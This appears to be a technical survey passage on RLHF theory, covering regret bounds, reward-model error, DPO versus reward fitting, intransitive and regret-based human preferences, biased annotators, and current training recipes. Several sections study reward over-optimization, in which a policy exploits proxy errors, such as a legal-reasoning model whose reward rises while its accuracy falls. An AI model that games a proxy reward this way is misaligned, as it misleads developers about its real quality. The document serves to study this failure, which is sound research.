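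The optimal policy for this reward model multiplies the bad answer's weight by e^(1/0.1), or about 22,000. Its probability of 0.001 becomes a weight of 22, against 0.999 for all other answers together, so the policy gives the bad answer about 96% of the time. The expected true reward falls from −0.001 to −0.96. With the penalty included, the policy is 1.6 below the optimum, while the untrained reference policy is less than 0.001 below it.

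A stronger penalty would have prevented this:

| β | Probability of the bad answer | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | −0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | −0.007 |
| 0.2 | 13% | −0.13 |
| 0.1 | 96% | −0.96 |
| 0.02 | practically 100% | −1.00 |

The squared-error bound behind the fast rates still holds here, but it depends on the reward model's error under policies between those for the true reward and the estimated reward. Under the optimized policy, the mean squared error is 3.8 instead of 0.004.

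Bad luck can cause such an error. Among 1,000 comparisons between reference answers, only about two include the bad answer. People reject it with probability 73% each time, so it has a 7% chance of winning both. Online learning can correct this error, because the next policy gives the bad answer constantly, and a few dozen comparisons show that people dislike it. The error can also come from the model class. If no function in the class can distinguish the bad answer from a good one, more comparisons don't help.

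The theorems below assume exact optimization, and those about comparisons also assume that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model.

### When a small average error is small enough

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) asked which training data rule out failures like the one above. They call a data distribution *safe* if every reward model with error at most ε on it leads to a policy with regret below L. The error is the model's average absolute error on the data, divided by the range of the true reward. The regret is that of a single policy, on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst, and it counts reward without the penalty.

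Without a penalty, any distribution that includes every answer is safe if ε is small enough. For a single prompt, it suffices that

ε < L · (smallest probability of any answer) / √2,

and this condition is the best possible up to the factor √2. In the example, if no answer is rarer than the bad one, L = 0.5 requires an error below 0.00035, but the reward model's error is 0.002. With 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 fragments, at least one has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁷⁰ or less, so no real reward model could meet the condition.

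Fluri and colleagues also prove a converse. Suppose some policy has regret of at least L and its answers together make up less than ε of the data. One can then construct a reward model that rates those answers highest and is right about everything else. Its average error is below ε, so the data distribution is unsafe.

They illustrate this with a chatbot that should refuse harmful requests. It could comply in many styles, such as writing a cat emoji in place of every space. Some of these styles will be very rare in the data. If there are at least 1/ε distinct styles, no data distribution is safe. For ε = 0.01 and 100 styles, at least one style makes up no more than 1% of the data, however the developers collect it.

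With a KL penalty and a small enough ε, training always improves on the reference policy, provided the data include every answer and the reference policy isn't already optimal for the regularized objective. But for any fixed ε, the guarantee fails if every prompt has some bad answer that the reference policy gives rarely enough.

The penalty only changes how rare the bad answer must be. An answer with reference probability p needs an estimated lead of about β · log(1/p) to get more than half of the policy's probability. At β = 0.1, that lead is 0.7 for an answer that appears once in a thousand times and 1.4 for one that appears once in a million. The rarer answer needs twice the overestimate but has a thousandth of the weight in the average error.

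In this argument, the reward model can overestimate by any amount. If the true and estimated rewards both lie between 0 and 1, the penalty provides protection, because the optimal policy for any reward between the two gives each answer at most e^(1/β) times its reference probability. The regularized gap is then at most e^(1/β)/(2β) times the mean squared error under the reference policy. With a mean squared error of 0.004, this bound is a useful 0.03 at β = 0.5, but at β = 0.02 the factor multiplying the error is about 10²³, which makes the bound worthless.

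Fluri and colleagues emphasize that their analysis is worst-case. A single bad reward model makes a distribution unsafe, even if training would almost never produce that model. They note that deep learning often does better than the worst case and leave open how many real failures their theorems explain. They call the results weak evidence that current techniques are not mature enough for high-stakes use. But the bad-luck calculation suggests that harmful errors need not be unusual. If 1,000 prompts each had a bad answer with two independent comparisons, about 70 of those answers would win both, and optimization would favor them.

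In experiments, average accuracy has also been an unreliable guide to how well the trained policy performs. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test of how often reward models pick the better answer, found that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared reward models by the policies they trained. Accuracy on prompts from the training set predicted policy performance much better than accuracy on RewardBench 2, which correlated negatively with performance.

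### When no candidate function is right

The logarithmic regret bounds assume that the true reward is in the learner's function class. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and measures the mismatch by ζ, the largest error that the best function in the class makes on any prompt and answer.

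Their algorithm relies on optimism, with ζ added to the usual uncertainty bonus. With probability at least 1 − δ, its regularized regret is

O((1/β) · (d · log(N·T/δ) + T·ζ²)),

where d measures the complexity of the class in the manner of the eluder dimension. If ζ is zero, this is the earlier bound of Zhao and colleagues. Otherwise, the extra term grows in proportion to T. The bound on the average gap then levels off at about ζ²/β instead of falling to zero. For ζ = 0.1 and constants set to one, this floor is 0.1 at β = 0.1 and 0.5 at β = 0.02.

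A simple case shows that some linear growth in regret is unavoidable for a learner that plays optimal policies for functions in its class. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference policy and have true rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, but every function in the class gives both the same reward. The best function gives both 0.5, so ζ = 0.1. The learner picks each answer half the time, however much data it has. At β = 0.1, it loses 0.043 per round, or 430 over 10,000 rounds. When ζ is much smaller than β, the loss per round is close to ζ²/(2β), which matches the theorem's squared dependence on ζ.

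If the mismatch is small, the linear term can take many rounds to overtake the logarithmic term. With d = 100, a thousand candidate functions, δ = 0.05 and constants again set to one, this takes about 220,000 rounds for ζ = 0.1 and 27 million for ζ = 0.01.

The theorem doesn't cover models that are accurate only on average, because ζ is the largest error anywhere. In the opening example, the root-mean-square error is 0.06 but the largest error is 2. The algorithm also requires ζ as an input. Hong and colleagues suggest running it with several candidate values and using a second algorithm to choose among them, which adds to the regret. They prove their results for numerical rewards and leave comparisons to future work. For decisions over H steps, the extra term in their bound is H³·T·ζ²/β, up to logarithms.

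### Fitting a reward first or fitting the policy directly

If both the true reward and the optimal policy are in their classes, unlimited data and exact optimization lead DPO to the same policy as RLHF with a separate reward model. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, worked out what happens when one or both classes are too small:

| True reward in reward class? | Best policy in policy class? | Which method does better under J |
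|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both reach the optimum |
| Yes | No | RLHF is never worse and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO is never worse and sometimes better |
| No | No, and both classes can express the same rewards | RLHF and offline DPO are equal; online DPO can beat both |
| No | No, and one class can express more | Either can win |

A small example helps explain the second row, which is the least obvious. Three answers have rewards of 0, 1 and −10, the reference policy gives them equally often, and β = 0.5. Suppose the policy class can't separate the last two answers, so it always gives them with equal probability. A reward model that can rate all three separately learns their true rewards. The last two average −4.5, so RLHF produces a policy that almost always gives the first.

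DPO fits the choices instead. The first answer wins 27% of its comparisons with the second and nearly all of those with the third, or 63% overall. DPO therefore treats it as only 0.55 better than the other two, and its policy still gives the disastrous third answer 20% of the time. The policy's objective value is −1.87, compared with −0.55 for RLHF. Once an answer loses nearly every comparison, lowering its reward further hardly changes the data but still lowers the expected reward.

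Collecting new comparisons doesn't always close this gap. Shi and colleagues give an example in which online DPO still performs worse than RLHF, even with a sampling rule designed to make its training objective resemble J.

In the third row, the reward model loses information that the policy needs. If it doesn't distinguish a good answer from a bad one, policy training can't restore the difference. DPO avoids this because it has no separate reward model. When the reward and policy classes are too small in the same way, online DPO can do better than either offline method. It compares answers from the current policy, so the fit is most accurate where it affects the result.

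Language models may be closer to the second row than the third. A reward model only has to score a finished text, while a policy also has to account for everything that could follow each fragment. Shi and colleagues argue that a policy is therefore more likely to be too simple than a reward model of the same size. InstructGPT's developers paired a reward model of 6 billion parameters with a policy of 175 billion.

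With limited data, reward learning and DPO can differ in accuracy even when the reward and policy classes are both large enough. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which each answer has two fragments and only k of the first fragment's d features affect the reward. A reward model can use this sparsity, but the corresponding DPO policy generally depends on all d features. After n comparisons, the mean squared error in reward differences is at most of order √(k · log d / n) for the reward model and at least of order d/n for DPO.

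With k = 5, d = 4,096 and constants set to one, the two formulas give 0.06 and 0.41 after 10,000 comparisons. But d/n falls faster as n grows, so the formulas imply that DPO is worse only up to about 400,000 comparisons.

Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using another model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last layers. RLHF did better than DPO with the weak policy and worse with the weak reward model, as predicted. It also did worse when both were weakened. In separate tests with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, fitting a reward model was more accurate than DPO when data were scarce. The experiments used three random seeds and a small, old model, so they confirm the direction of the effects but provide little evidence of their size in current systems.

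### How optimization turns a useful reward harmful

*Reward over-optimization* means that further training on a fitted reward lowers the true reward. The fitted reward, or *proxy*, can be useful at first. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three answers of true quality 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, which the reference policy gives 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. The proxy is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious score. Suppose this score is 1 for the worst answer and 0 for the others. Under the reference policy, the proxy and true quality still have a correlation of 0.82. Here is what happens as the penalty weakens:

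| β | Probability of the worst answer | Average proxy reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.2 | 5% | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

The proxy reward rises throughout, but true quality peaks near β = 0.1 and then collapses.

Not every error has this effect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding a constant to every reward makes the proxy wrong without changing any ranking, so optimization does no harm. The harm depends on whether the errors favor the answers that optimization selects.

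Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human comparisons were too expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true, or "gold", reward. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels and optimized a policy against each proxy, without a KL penalty in most runs.

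They used PPO and *best-of-n* sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Let d now be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in gold reward followed these curves, with a and b fitted to the data:

- best-of-n: d · (a − b·d)
- PPO: d · (a − b·log d)

According to these formulas, best-of-n loses its entire gain when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak, and PPO does so at about seven times. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula based on data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

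Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold rewards, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Adding a KL penalty didn't improve the gold reward at a given distance from the starting policy. It stopped the policy earlier along the same curve, as training for fewer steps would have, although Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings. In the theorems, the penalty always has a benefit because it is part of the objective.

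Gao and colleagues also considered whether random errors could explain the decline. If the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, the gold reward rises on average by half as much as the proxy reward. It never falls as the proxy reward rises, so the observed decline requires a different kind of error.

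DPO can over-optimize as well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers and found that the PPO formula also fits these win rates.

### Fresh comparisons help, but not completely

These experiments collected comparisons only once. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested a loop closer to the one in the regret theorems. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model compared the answers. They then fitted a new 70-million-parameter proxy and trained a 410-million-parameter policy on it for 6,000 PPO steps. They used a very weak penalty (β = 0.0001) and repeated most runs with eight random seeds.

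In the first round, the gold reward became negative once the KL divergence exceeded about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence. Fitting the proxy to the comparisons from all rounds worked best, as most online algorithms in the theory also do. But the improvements leveled off after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after four.

Starting each round from the original policy was the most reliable option. Training that continued from the previous round's policy couldn't recover from earlier over-optimization, and the average gold reward didn't rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

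The results are consistent with the theory that comparisons from the current policy correct errors that offline data miss, but they don't show why a gap remained. A proxy with 70 million parameters may be too small to match the outputs of a model a hundred times larger, or four rounds may have provided too little data. Proxies with 160 million parameters did better, which supports the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second.

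Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much true reward a given number of comparisons can support. In their model, each answer's true reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any one prompt. With n comparisons, chosen in advance, the average gain over the starting policy is at most

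s · √(2 · min{KL, log(1 + 2·p·n)}),

where KL is the allowed divergence. The logarithm arises because n comparisons involve at most 2n answers, and the expected maximum of m normal draws grows only like √(2·log m). For p = 0.01, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the data limit from 3.3 to 4.5 standard deviations. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let the allowed divergence grow with log(p·n).

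Tests of the formula used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and measured the highest gold reward on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers each. A curve proportional to √log n, plus a constant, explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise and about 95% to 96% with Bradley–Terry noise, which changed a third of the labels.

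A curve in log n fitted the smallest proxy almost equally well, and slightly better with noise, so the exact shape is uncertain. The experiment also selected or reweighted answers from the starting model instead of training a policy, which leaves out any behavior that appears only during training.

The theory behind the formula explains why gains level off, but not why they reverse. To show that a policy can come close to the limit, Aouad and colleagues use an ideal proxy that equals the expected true reward given the data. Past some point, optimizing this proxy further no longer raises the true reward, but on average it doesn't lower it either.

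*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an early drop in accuracy during GRPO training of a model for legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. After all 476 steps, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions was 43 percentage points lower than before training. The answers had become 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon.

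At step 45, the logged KL divergence was only about 0.007. Gao and colleagues caution against comparing KL values between training methods, but this policy had barely moved by any of the rules above. A KL limit based on the amount of data would not have prevented the decline, because the proxy rewarded the wrong behavior from the start.

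## What if people's choices do not follow the assumed preference model?

Suppose three equally large groups of raters judge answers A, B and C to the same prompt. The first group ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but two thirds of all raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so the majority preference forms a cycle.

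No reward function in which the higher-reward answer wins more often can fit these choices, because A would need a higher reward than B, B than C, and C than A. A learner can still fit a Bradley–Terry reward, but the result depends on which pairs it has compared. With equal numbers of comparisons for all three pairs, the best fit gives every answer the same reward. With only comparisons of A with B and of B with C, the fit predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, but C actually wins 67% of the time. Regret against the answer with the highest reward is undefined here, because there is no true reward and the fitted one changes with the data.

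The Bradley–Terry model can also fail when preferences are not circular. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, the model implies that A beats C about 99% of the time. If A actually beats C only 60% of the time, A is still the best answer, but the model is wrong about how often people choose it over C.

### A policy that no rival beats

One can replace the reward with a game between two policies. Both answer the same prompt, and the policy whose answer the person prefers wins. In the example, a policy that always gives A loses two thirds of its comparisons to a rival that always gives C. A policy that gives each answer a third of the time wins exactly half of its comparisons against any rival. This policy is called the von Neumann winner in the theory of dueling bandits.

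With a KL penalty on both players, the objective for policies π and π′ becomes

J(π, π′) = P(π beats π′) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) + β · KL(π′ ‖ π₀).

The first player tries to make this large and the second tries to make it small. The game has a unique *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of policies from which neither player gains by switching. Both players use the same policy π⋆ there, and the value is one half. For a single prompt, this policy satisfies

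π⋆(y) = π₀(y) · exp(P(y beats π⋆)/β) / Z.

The probability of beating π⋆ replaces the reward in the formula. Because π⋆ now appears on both sides, a learner has to solve for it instead of computing it directly.

Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C with probabilities 80%, 10% and 10%, and β = 0.05. The equilibrium is about 45%, 13% and 42%. C gains the most because it beats A, the most common answer. A rival that always gave C would win 55% of its comparisons with the equilibrium policy, but its larger KL penalty would outweigh that advantage. So with a penalty, the equilibrium policy can win less than half the time against some rivals.

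The gap of a policy π is one half minus the lowest value of J(π, π′) over all rivals π′. In this example, the reference policy has a gap of 0.03. Regret is again the sum of the gaps over all rounds, and it counts only the first player's policy, which the developer would release.

Even when the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the game's equilibrium differs from the policy that maximizes the usual reward objective. With rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, a uniform reference policy and β = 0.5, the equilibrium gives the three answers probabilities of 0.41, 0.33 and 0.26, while the reward objective gives them 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Winning probabilities differ less than rewards do, so the same β keeps the policy closer to the reference.

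The equilibrium also doesn't resolve the disagreement between the groups. A system given each user's group could provide every user with their favorite answer, while the uniform mixture does so only a third of the time.

### Rates without a hidden reward

*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) studied this game for preference functions that need not come from a reward. Wu and colleagues say that the paper's method relies on optimism and that its sample bound implies regret of order √T.

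In October 2025, Wu and colleagues lowered this to

O(e^(1/β) · d · log(N·T/δ))

with greedy sampling. N now counts candidate preference functions instead of rewards, and d is the eluder dimension of that class. The offline requirement fell from 1/ε² to 1/ε comparisons.

The learned policy and the equilibrium policy face different rivals, which complicates the proof. Wu and colleagues take the rival that does best against the learned policy and consider the best reply to it. This achieves at least the equilibrium value, so the gap is at most the difference between how well that reply and the learned policy do against the same rival. With the rival fixed, the probability of beating it acts as a reward, and the KL penalty again makes the loss proportional to the squared error.

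Dropping the assumption of a hidden reward makes the model class larger. For 100 answers to one prompt, the learner must estimate 99 differences for a reward function, but 4,950 separate probabilities for an unrestricted preference function. The bound also requires that the true preference function be in the class and that the learner compute the exact equilibrium for its estimate in every round. As in the Bradley–Terry case, the factor e^(1/β) makes the bound very large when β is small. Wu and colleagues tested the method in simulations, which can't show whether real annotators' choices fit such a class.

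Lee and colleagues avoid both the exponential factor and the separate probability for every pair by assuming *bilinear* preferences. Each answer has a list φ of p known features, and

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(φ₁ᵀ Θ φ₂),

where Θ is an unknown matrix that changes sign when one exchanges rows and columns. This condition ensures that an answer wins exactly half its comparisons with itself. The model can represent the circle with just two features. Place A, B and C at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, use their coordinates as features, and let the score be 0.8 times the sine of the angle from the first answer to the second. Each answer then beats the next one two thirds of the time. If one feature is the same for every answer, the model also includes Bradley–Terry choices with a linear reward.

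Here are the known rates, without constants and, except in the second row, without further logarithms:

| Work | Preferences allowed | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, 2024 | Any in a known class | √T |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | Any in a known class | e^(1/β) · d · log(N·T/δ) |
| Lee and colleagues, 2026, greedy sampling | Bilinear | Smaller of p⁴·log²T/(β·C) and p²·√(T/C) |
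| Lee and colleagues, 2026, explore then commit | Bilinear, Θ of rank at most 2r | Smaller of √(r·T/β)/C² and r^(1/3)·T^(2/3)/C^(4/3) |

The method in the last row first explores by collecting comparisons, then fits a low-rank matrix and keeps the resulting policy. Its bound doesn't contain p explicitly, which can help when there are many features but only a few preference patterns.

The √T bound for greedy sampling relies on the coverage assumption behind C, that the available answers vary in every direction of feature space. The features have length at most 1, so the average squared variation in the weakest direction can't exceed 1/p, and C should shrink as p grows. With ten features, C = 0.05 and all constants and omitted logarithms set to one, the bound falls below 1 per round only after 200,000 rounds. Lee and colleagues cite research on intransitive human choice going back to 1954,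 but they chose the bilinear form because it is mathematically tractable. Their theorems assume that people follow it.

### Do people judge results or decisions?

A hidden reward can exist even if people don't choose between clips by comparing the rewards in them. Suppose a delivery robot loses one dollar with every step. In one clip it takes two steps towards its destination, and in another it takes two steps away. The robot loses two dollars in both clips, so someone comparing total rewards would be indifferent, but most people would presumably prefer the first.

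Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call the usual assumption the *partial-return model*. It applies the sigmoid to the difference between the summed rewards of two clips. They propose using each clip's *regret* instead. Here regret isn't the sum of a learner's gaps over rounds, but the amount by which the decisions in one clip fall short of optimal ones:

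regret = (best value possible from the start) − (rewards in the clip + best value possible from the end).

This version applies to environments without chance. The two steps towards the destination in the first clip have no regret. The two steps in the second clip have a total regret of 4, because the robot has spent two dollars and now needs two more to get back to where it was. With the sigmoid, people would prefer the first clip 98% of the time.

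Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons generated by the regret model always reveal which policies are optimal. Optimal clips are exactly those with zero regret, so they are the most preferred, and they show which action is right in each state. Comparisons generated by the partial-return model can fail to reveal the optimal policies. If all clips have the same length, adding two dollars to the reward for every step changes no choice probability. But a step that costs one dollar then earns one dollar, so the best policy is to never arrive.

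The data come from 50 people recruited online, who gave 1,812 preferences about a van on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars and hitting a sheep cost 50. On held-out choices, the average log loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the partial-return model, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The two models assigned people's actual choices probabilities of roughly 57% and 54% on average. The regret model predicted better but still left much of people's behavior unexplained.

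With roughly 20 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to nearly optimal policies more often than the partial-return model did, but both always did so with 180 or more. Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help the partial-return model, which did worse than a random policy without that batch.

This evidence comes from real people, but they had learned the rewards in a tutorial and passed a comprehension test. The model also assumes that people can recognize good decisions, which is harder in fields they don't know well. The identifiability proof requires every pair of clips to appear infinitely often, so it gives no rate for a finite number of comparisons.

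The two models are the same for ordinary chatbot training. Knox and colleagues note that they coincide when both clips start in the same state, run to the end and involve no chance. Two complete answers to one prompt meet these conditions. The distinction matters when people judge unfinished reasoning or part of an agent's work.

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, apply the regret model to such cases. Their method, RePO, replaces the DPO score for a step o_t with

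β · [log(π(o_t)/π₀(o_t)) + average of log(π(o)/μ(o)) over later steps o],

where μ is the policy that wrote the text and each probability depends on the text so far. The first part is DPO's own score. The second part lowers the score if the rest of the text is less likely under the policy being trained than under the one that wrote it. Developers often don't know μ, so there is also a version that does without it.

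With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, RePO reached a length-adjusted win rate of 55.1% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 32.9% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, however, KTO scored 63.9% and RePO 60.1%. KTO learns from answers marked good or bad and weighs losses more heavily than gains.

Kim, Cho and colleagues also tested whether RePO already accounts for people's dislike of unfinished solutions. They cut the ends off correct mathematical solutions and added pairs in which the complete version was preferred. With a smaller model, this raised DPO's accuracy on school mathematics from 72.6% to 77.7% but left RePO's almost unchanged at about 80%. The result is hard to interpret because DPO scored 77.3% on the same benchmark without the extra pairs in the paper's main comparison.

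These tests used no human annotators. The general preference data were synthetic, with GPT models as judges, and the mathematical comparisons came from checking answers. The results therefore show that the new training loss can work, but they do not show that people choose by regret.

### Feedback that depends on the reader's state

A person who reads a long answer may become confused halfway through and judge the rest more harshly. The learner observes the text and the judgment, but not the confusion. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2025) models this with a hidden internal state that changes during the interaction. At certain points, the person gives feedback that depends on this state and the latest action.

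To make the problem tractable, they assume that a fixed but unknown function, the *decoder*, turns the history of an interaction into the person's state. Both the decoder and the reward function must belong to known classes. For comparisons between two policies, the regret is then of order

(k·S·√(H·A) + Σ √(d_h · c_h)) · √T

up to logarithms, where k is the number of points at which people give feedback and the sum runs over those points. The eluder dimension d_h measures how hard the combined effect of decoder and reward is to learn at point h, and c_h is roughly the logarithm of the number of candidate functions. The first term, with S states, A actions and H steps, is the cost of learning how the environment responds. A text just grows by each chosen fragment, so for language models the difficulty lies in the second term.

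That term can be enormous if feedback depends arbitrarily on the whole history. Kausik and colleagues illustrate this with a combination lock that has six digits with ten options each, giving a million combinations. If feedback comes only at the end, every algorithm has a worst-case regret of order √(10⁶·T), which is no better than linear until about a million rounds. If a click follows each correct digit, the relevant dimension for one of their algorithms drops from about a million to ten. Asking people about intermediate steps can therefore greatly reduce the data needed, provided their reactions at each step build on the earlier ones.

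Kausik and colleagues count the shortfall of both policies and show that a standard algorithm for numerical feedback fails here if it treats the pair as a single policy. It learns to make the first answer win as often as possible, which it can do by pairing a good policy with a very bad one. For answers with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, it would pair the best with the worst. The best would win 73% of the time, but the average shortfall of the two would be 0.5 in every round. Kausik and colleagues instead run the most uncertain pair among the policies that could still be optimal, generalizing an idea from Pacchiano, Saha and Lee.

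The decoder can represent confusion caused by the text, and the theory also covers random variation in people's reactions. But a rater who becomes stricter over a week gives different average feedback to the same text, which no fixed function of that text can represent. The work is mainly theoretical and has no data from annotators to show whether a manageable class of decoders describes them.

### Several annotators who are not quite right

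Developers usually combine judgments from several people or models. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, ask how much this helps if all the sources are somewhat biased. They suppose that an ideal judge would prefer the learner's answer in round t to one from the reference policy with probability p_t, based on a true reward. Source m uses a different probability, p_t^m. The *imperfection budget* ω limits the total deviation of every source:

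|p_1^m − p_1| + |p_2^m − p_2| + … + |p_T^m − p_T| ≤ ω.

The deviations may differ between sources and depend on what happened before. Regret is measured by the ideal judge, as the learner's lost probability of beating the reference policy. With M sources, a reward that is linear in d features and known dynamics, it is at most of order

d·√(T/M) + d·ω

up to logarithms. More annotators reduce the first term by averaging out random choices, but they don't reduce the second. No algorithm can do better than max(√(T/M), ω) on all such problems, so the dependence on T, M and ω is essentially the best possible.

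A small example shows why regret of order ω is unavoidable. Suppose there are two answers, one with a true probability of 1/2 + ω/T of beating the reference answer and the other with a probability of exactly 1/2. If the annotators choose every label by coin toss, their total deviation stays within ω, but the learner cannot tell from the labels which answer is better. It therefore picks the wrong one half the time on average and loses about ω/2.

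Simply pooling all labels can be much worse. Shi, Liang and colleagues construct a case in which an optimistic learner that treats the pooled labels as unbiased has regret of order ω·√T, up to the maximum of T. The table compares the rates for 10,000 rounds, with constants and logarithms left out:

| Budget ω | Best possible, one source | Best possible, 100 sources | Worst case when pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
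| 1 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Their algorithm prevents this by giving less weight to comparisons about which the earlier data provide little information. A biased label does the most damage on these comparisons because few other labels can correct it. The algorithm requires an upper limit on ω. Setting the limit to √(T/M) does not worsen the rate, but there is no useful guarantee if the true budget ω is larger.

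The budget ω covers all of training, so even a small constant bias eventually makes it large. If a rater likes long answers a little too much and this shifts every choice probability by 0.05, ω is 500 after 10,000 rounds and 50,000 after a million. Both ω and the regret bound then grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T. The guarantee is useful only if annotators' average deviation shrinks as training continues, for example because developers find and correct the annotators' mistakes. The gain from more sources also requires their random errors to be independent.

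Genuine disagreement doesn't fit this framework. In the example of the three groups, two groups prefer one answer in each pair and the third prefers the other. When the two answers differ, the three groups' deviations add up to at least 1, whatever probability the ideal judge assigns. If the answers differ in every round, at least one group has a budget of T/3 or more, and the bound is linear in T. Shi, Liang and colleagues leave the case of several legitimate objectives to future work. Their results rest on proofs, and nobody can calculate ω from real annotation data without knowing what the ideal judge would have chosen.

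## Why do many RLHF papers offer no formal analysis?

The theorems assume that a person compares two answers while the model learns, but much of current training has no such person. *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report on a family of open language models, describes 200,000 preference pairs for the version that writes out its reasoning. To make each pair, the developers gave the same prompt to a model with 32 billion parameters and one with 0.6 billion, and marked the larger model's answer as preferred. Further training on the larger model's answers alone had made Olmo 3 worse, but training on the pairs with DPO improved it on a wide range of tests.

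It is unclear what a regret bound for this stage would measure. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of preferring an answer depends on what the answer says. Here the label depends on which model wrote the answer, so if both models wrote the same text, one copy would still be labeled better. The labels only have to be right often enough for training to help, and the developers could check that by testing the trained model.

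### How much current training uses people's preferences

InstructGPT was closer to the theory, because OpenAI fitted its reward model to people's comparisons and trained the policy with a KL penalty. It used about 30,000 instances of human feedback, according to Wu and Sun. Meta's Llama 2 team later used about 1.4 million newly collected comparisons and 1.5 million from public sources, according to Xiong and colleagues.

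Since then, automatic checks have taken over much of the grading. A program can compare a mathematical result with the known solution or run code against tests, then return a reward of 1 or 0. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes this method as "dispensing with the need for human feedback" while keeping the objective of RLHF. In the reinforcement-learning stage of *Olmo 3*, about 80% of the 105,000 prompts for the reasoning version have such rewards. The other 20% are general chat, for which another language model grades each answer between 0 and 1. In the version without extended reasoning, chat makes up 29% of 172,000 prompts.

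*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) calls training on automatic checks its primary stage. RLHF is the last of three reinforcement-learning stages and is meant to improve how the model follows instructions and interacts with users.

When papers still use RLHF, the human judgments often come only from old data. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) trains a *generative reward model*, a language model that reasons about answers before scoring them, on data that includes public collections of human preferences. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses the same kind of data and has a reward model compare every pair of answers to a prompt. For eight answers, the model would make all 28 comparisons. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses the term RLHF for training against an existing open reward model. The prompts come from a well-known set of human comparisons, but this stage does not use the human labels.

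*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses simple rules to check answers where possible. For other tasks, the model being trained also judges the answers against written criteria, and the report says this takes "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". The developers train more than ten specialist models this way, then train a single model to imitate them.

These training recipes are all public, and companies that publish less may collect more human comparisons. Prompt counts are also a rough measure of effort, since a long programming task can take far more computation than a chat reply. But where outsiders can inspect a model's training, newly collected human preferences make up little or none of it.

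### Theorem and practice side by side

| Condition | In the theorems | In recent open recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Who labels | People who follow a fixed model of choice | A rule based on model size (*Olmo 3*); a reward model (*Rufus-Air*); the trained model itself (*DeepSeek-V4*) |
| How often labels are refreshed | Every round or every batch | Automatic scores for every new answer, but no new human labels in *Rufus-Air* |
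| Batch size | One comparison, or as many as the proof requires | 128 prompts with 8 outputs each per step when training the reward model of *Nemotron 3 Nano* |
| Exactness of the fit | The exact best fit and the exact best policy | One pass of DPO over the data, with the learning rate and amount of data chosen by trial (*Olmo 3*) |
| Reference policy | Fixed, and often the source of the second answer | No KL penalty towards one in the reinforcement-learning stage of *Olmo 3* |
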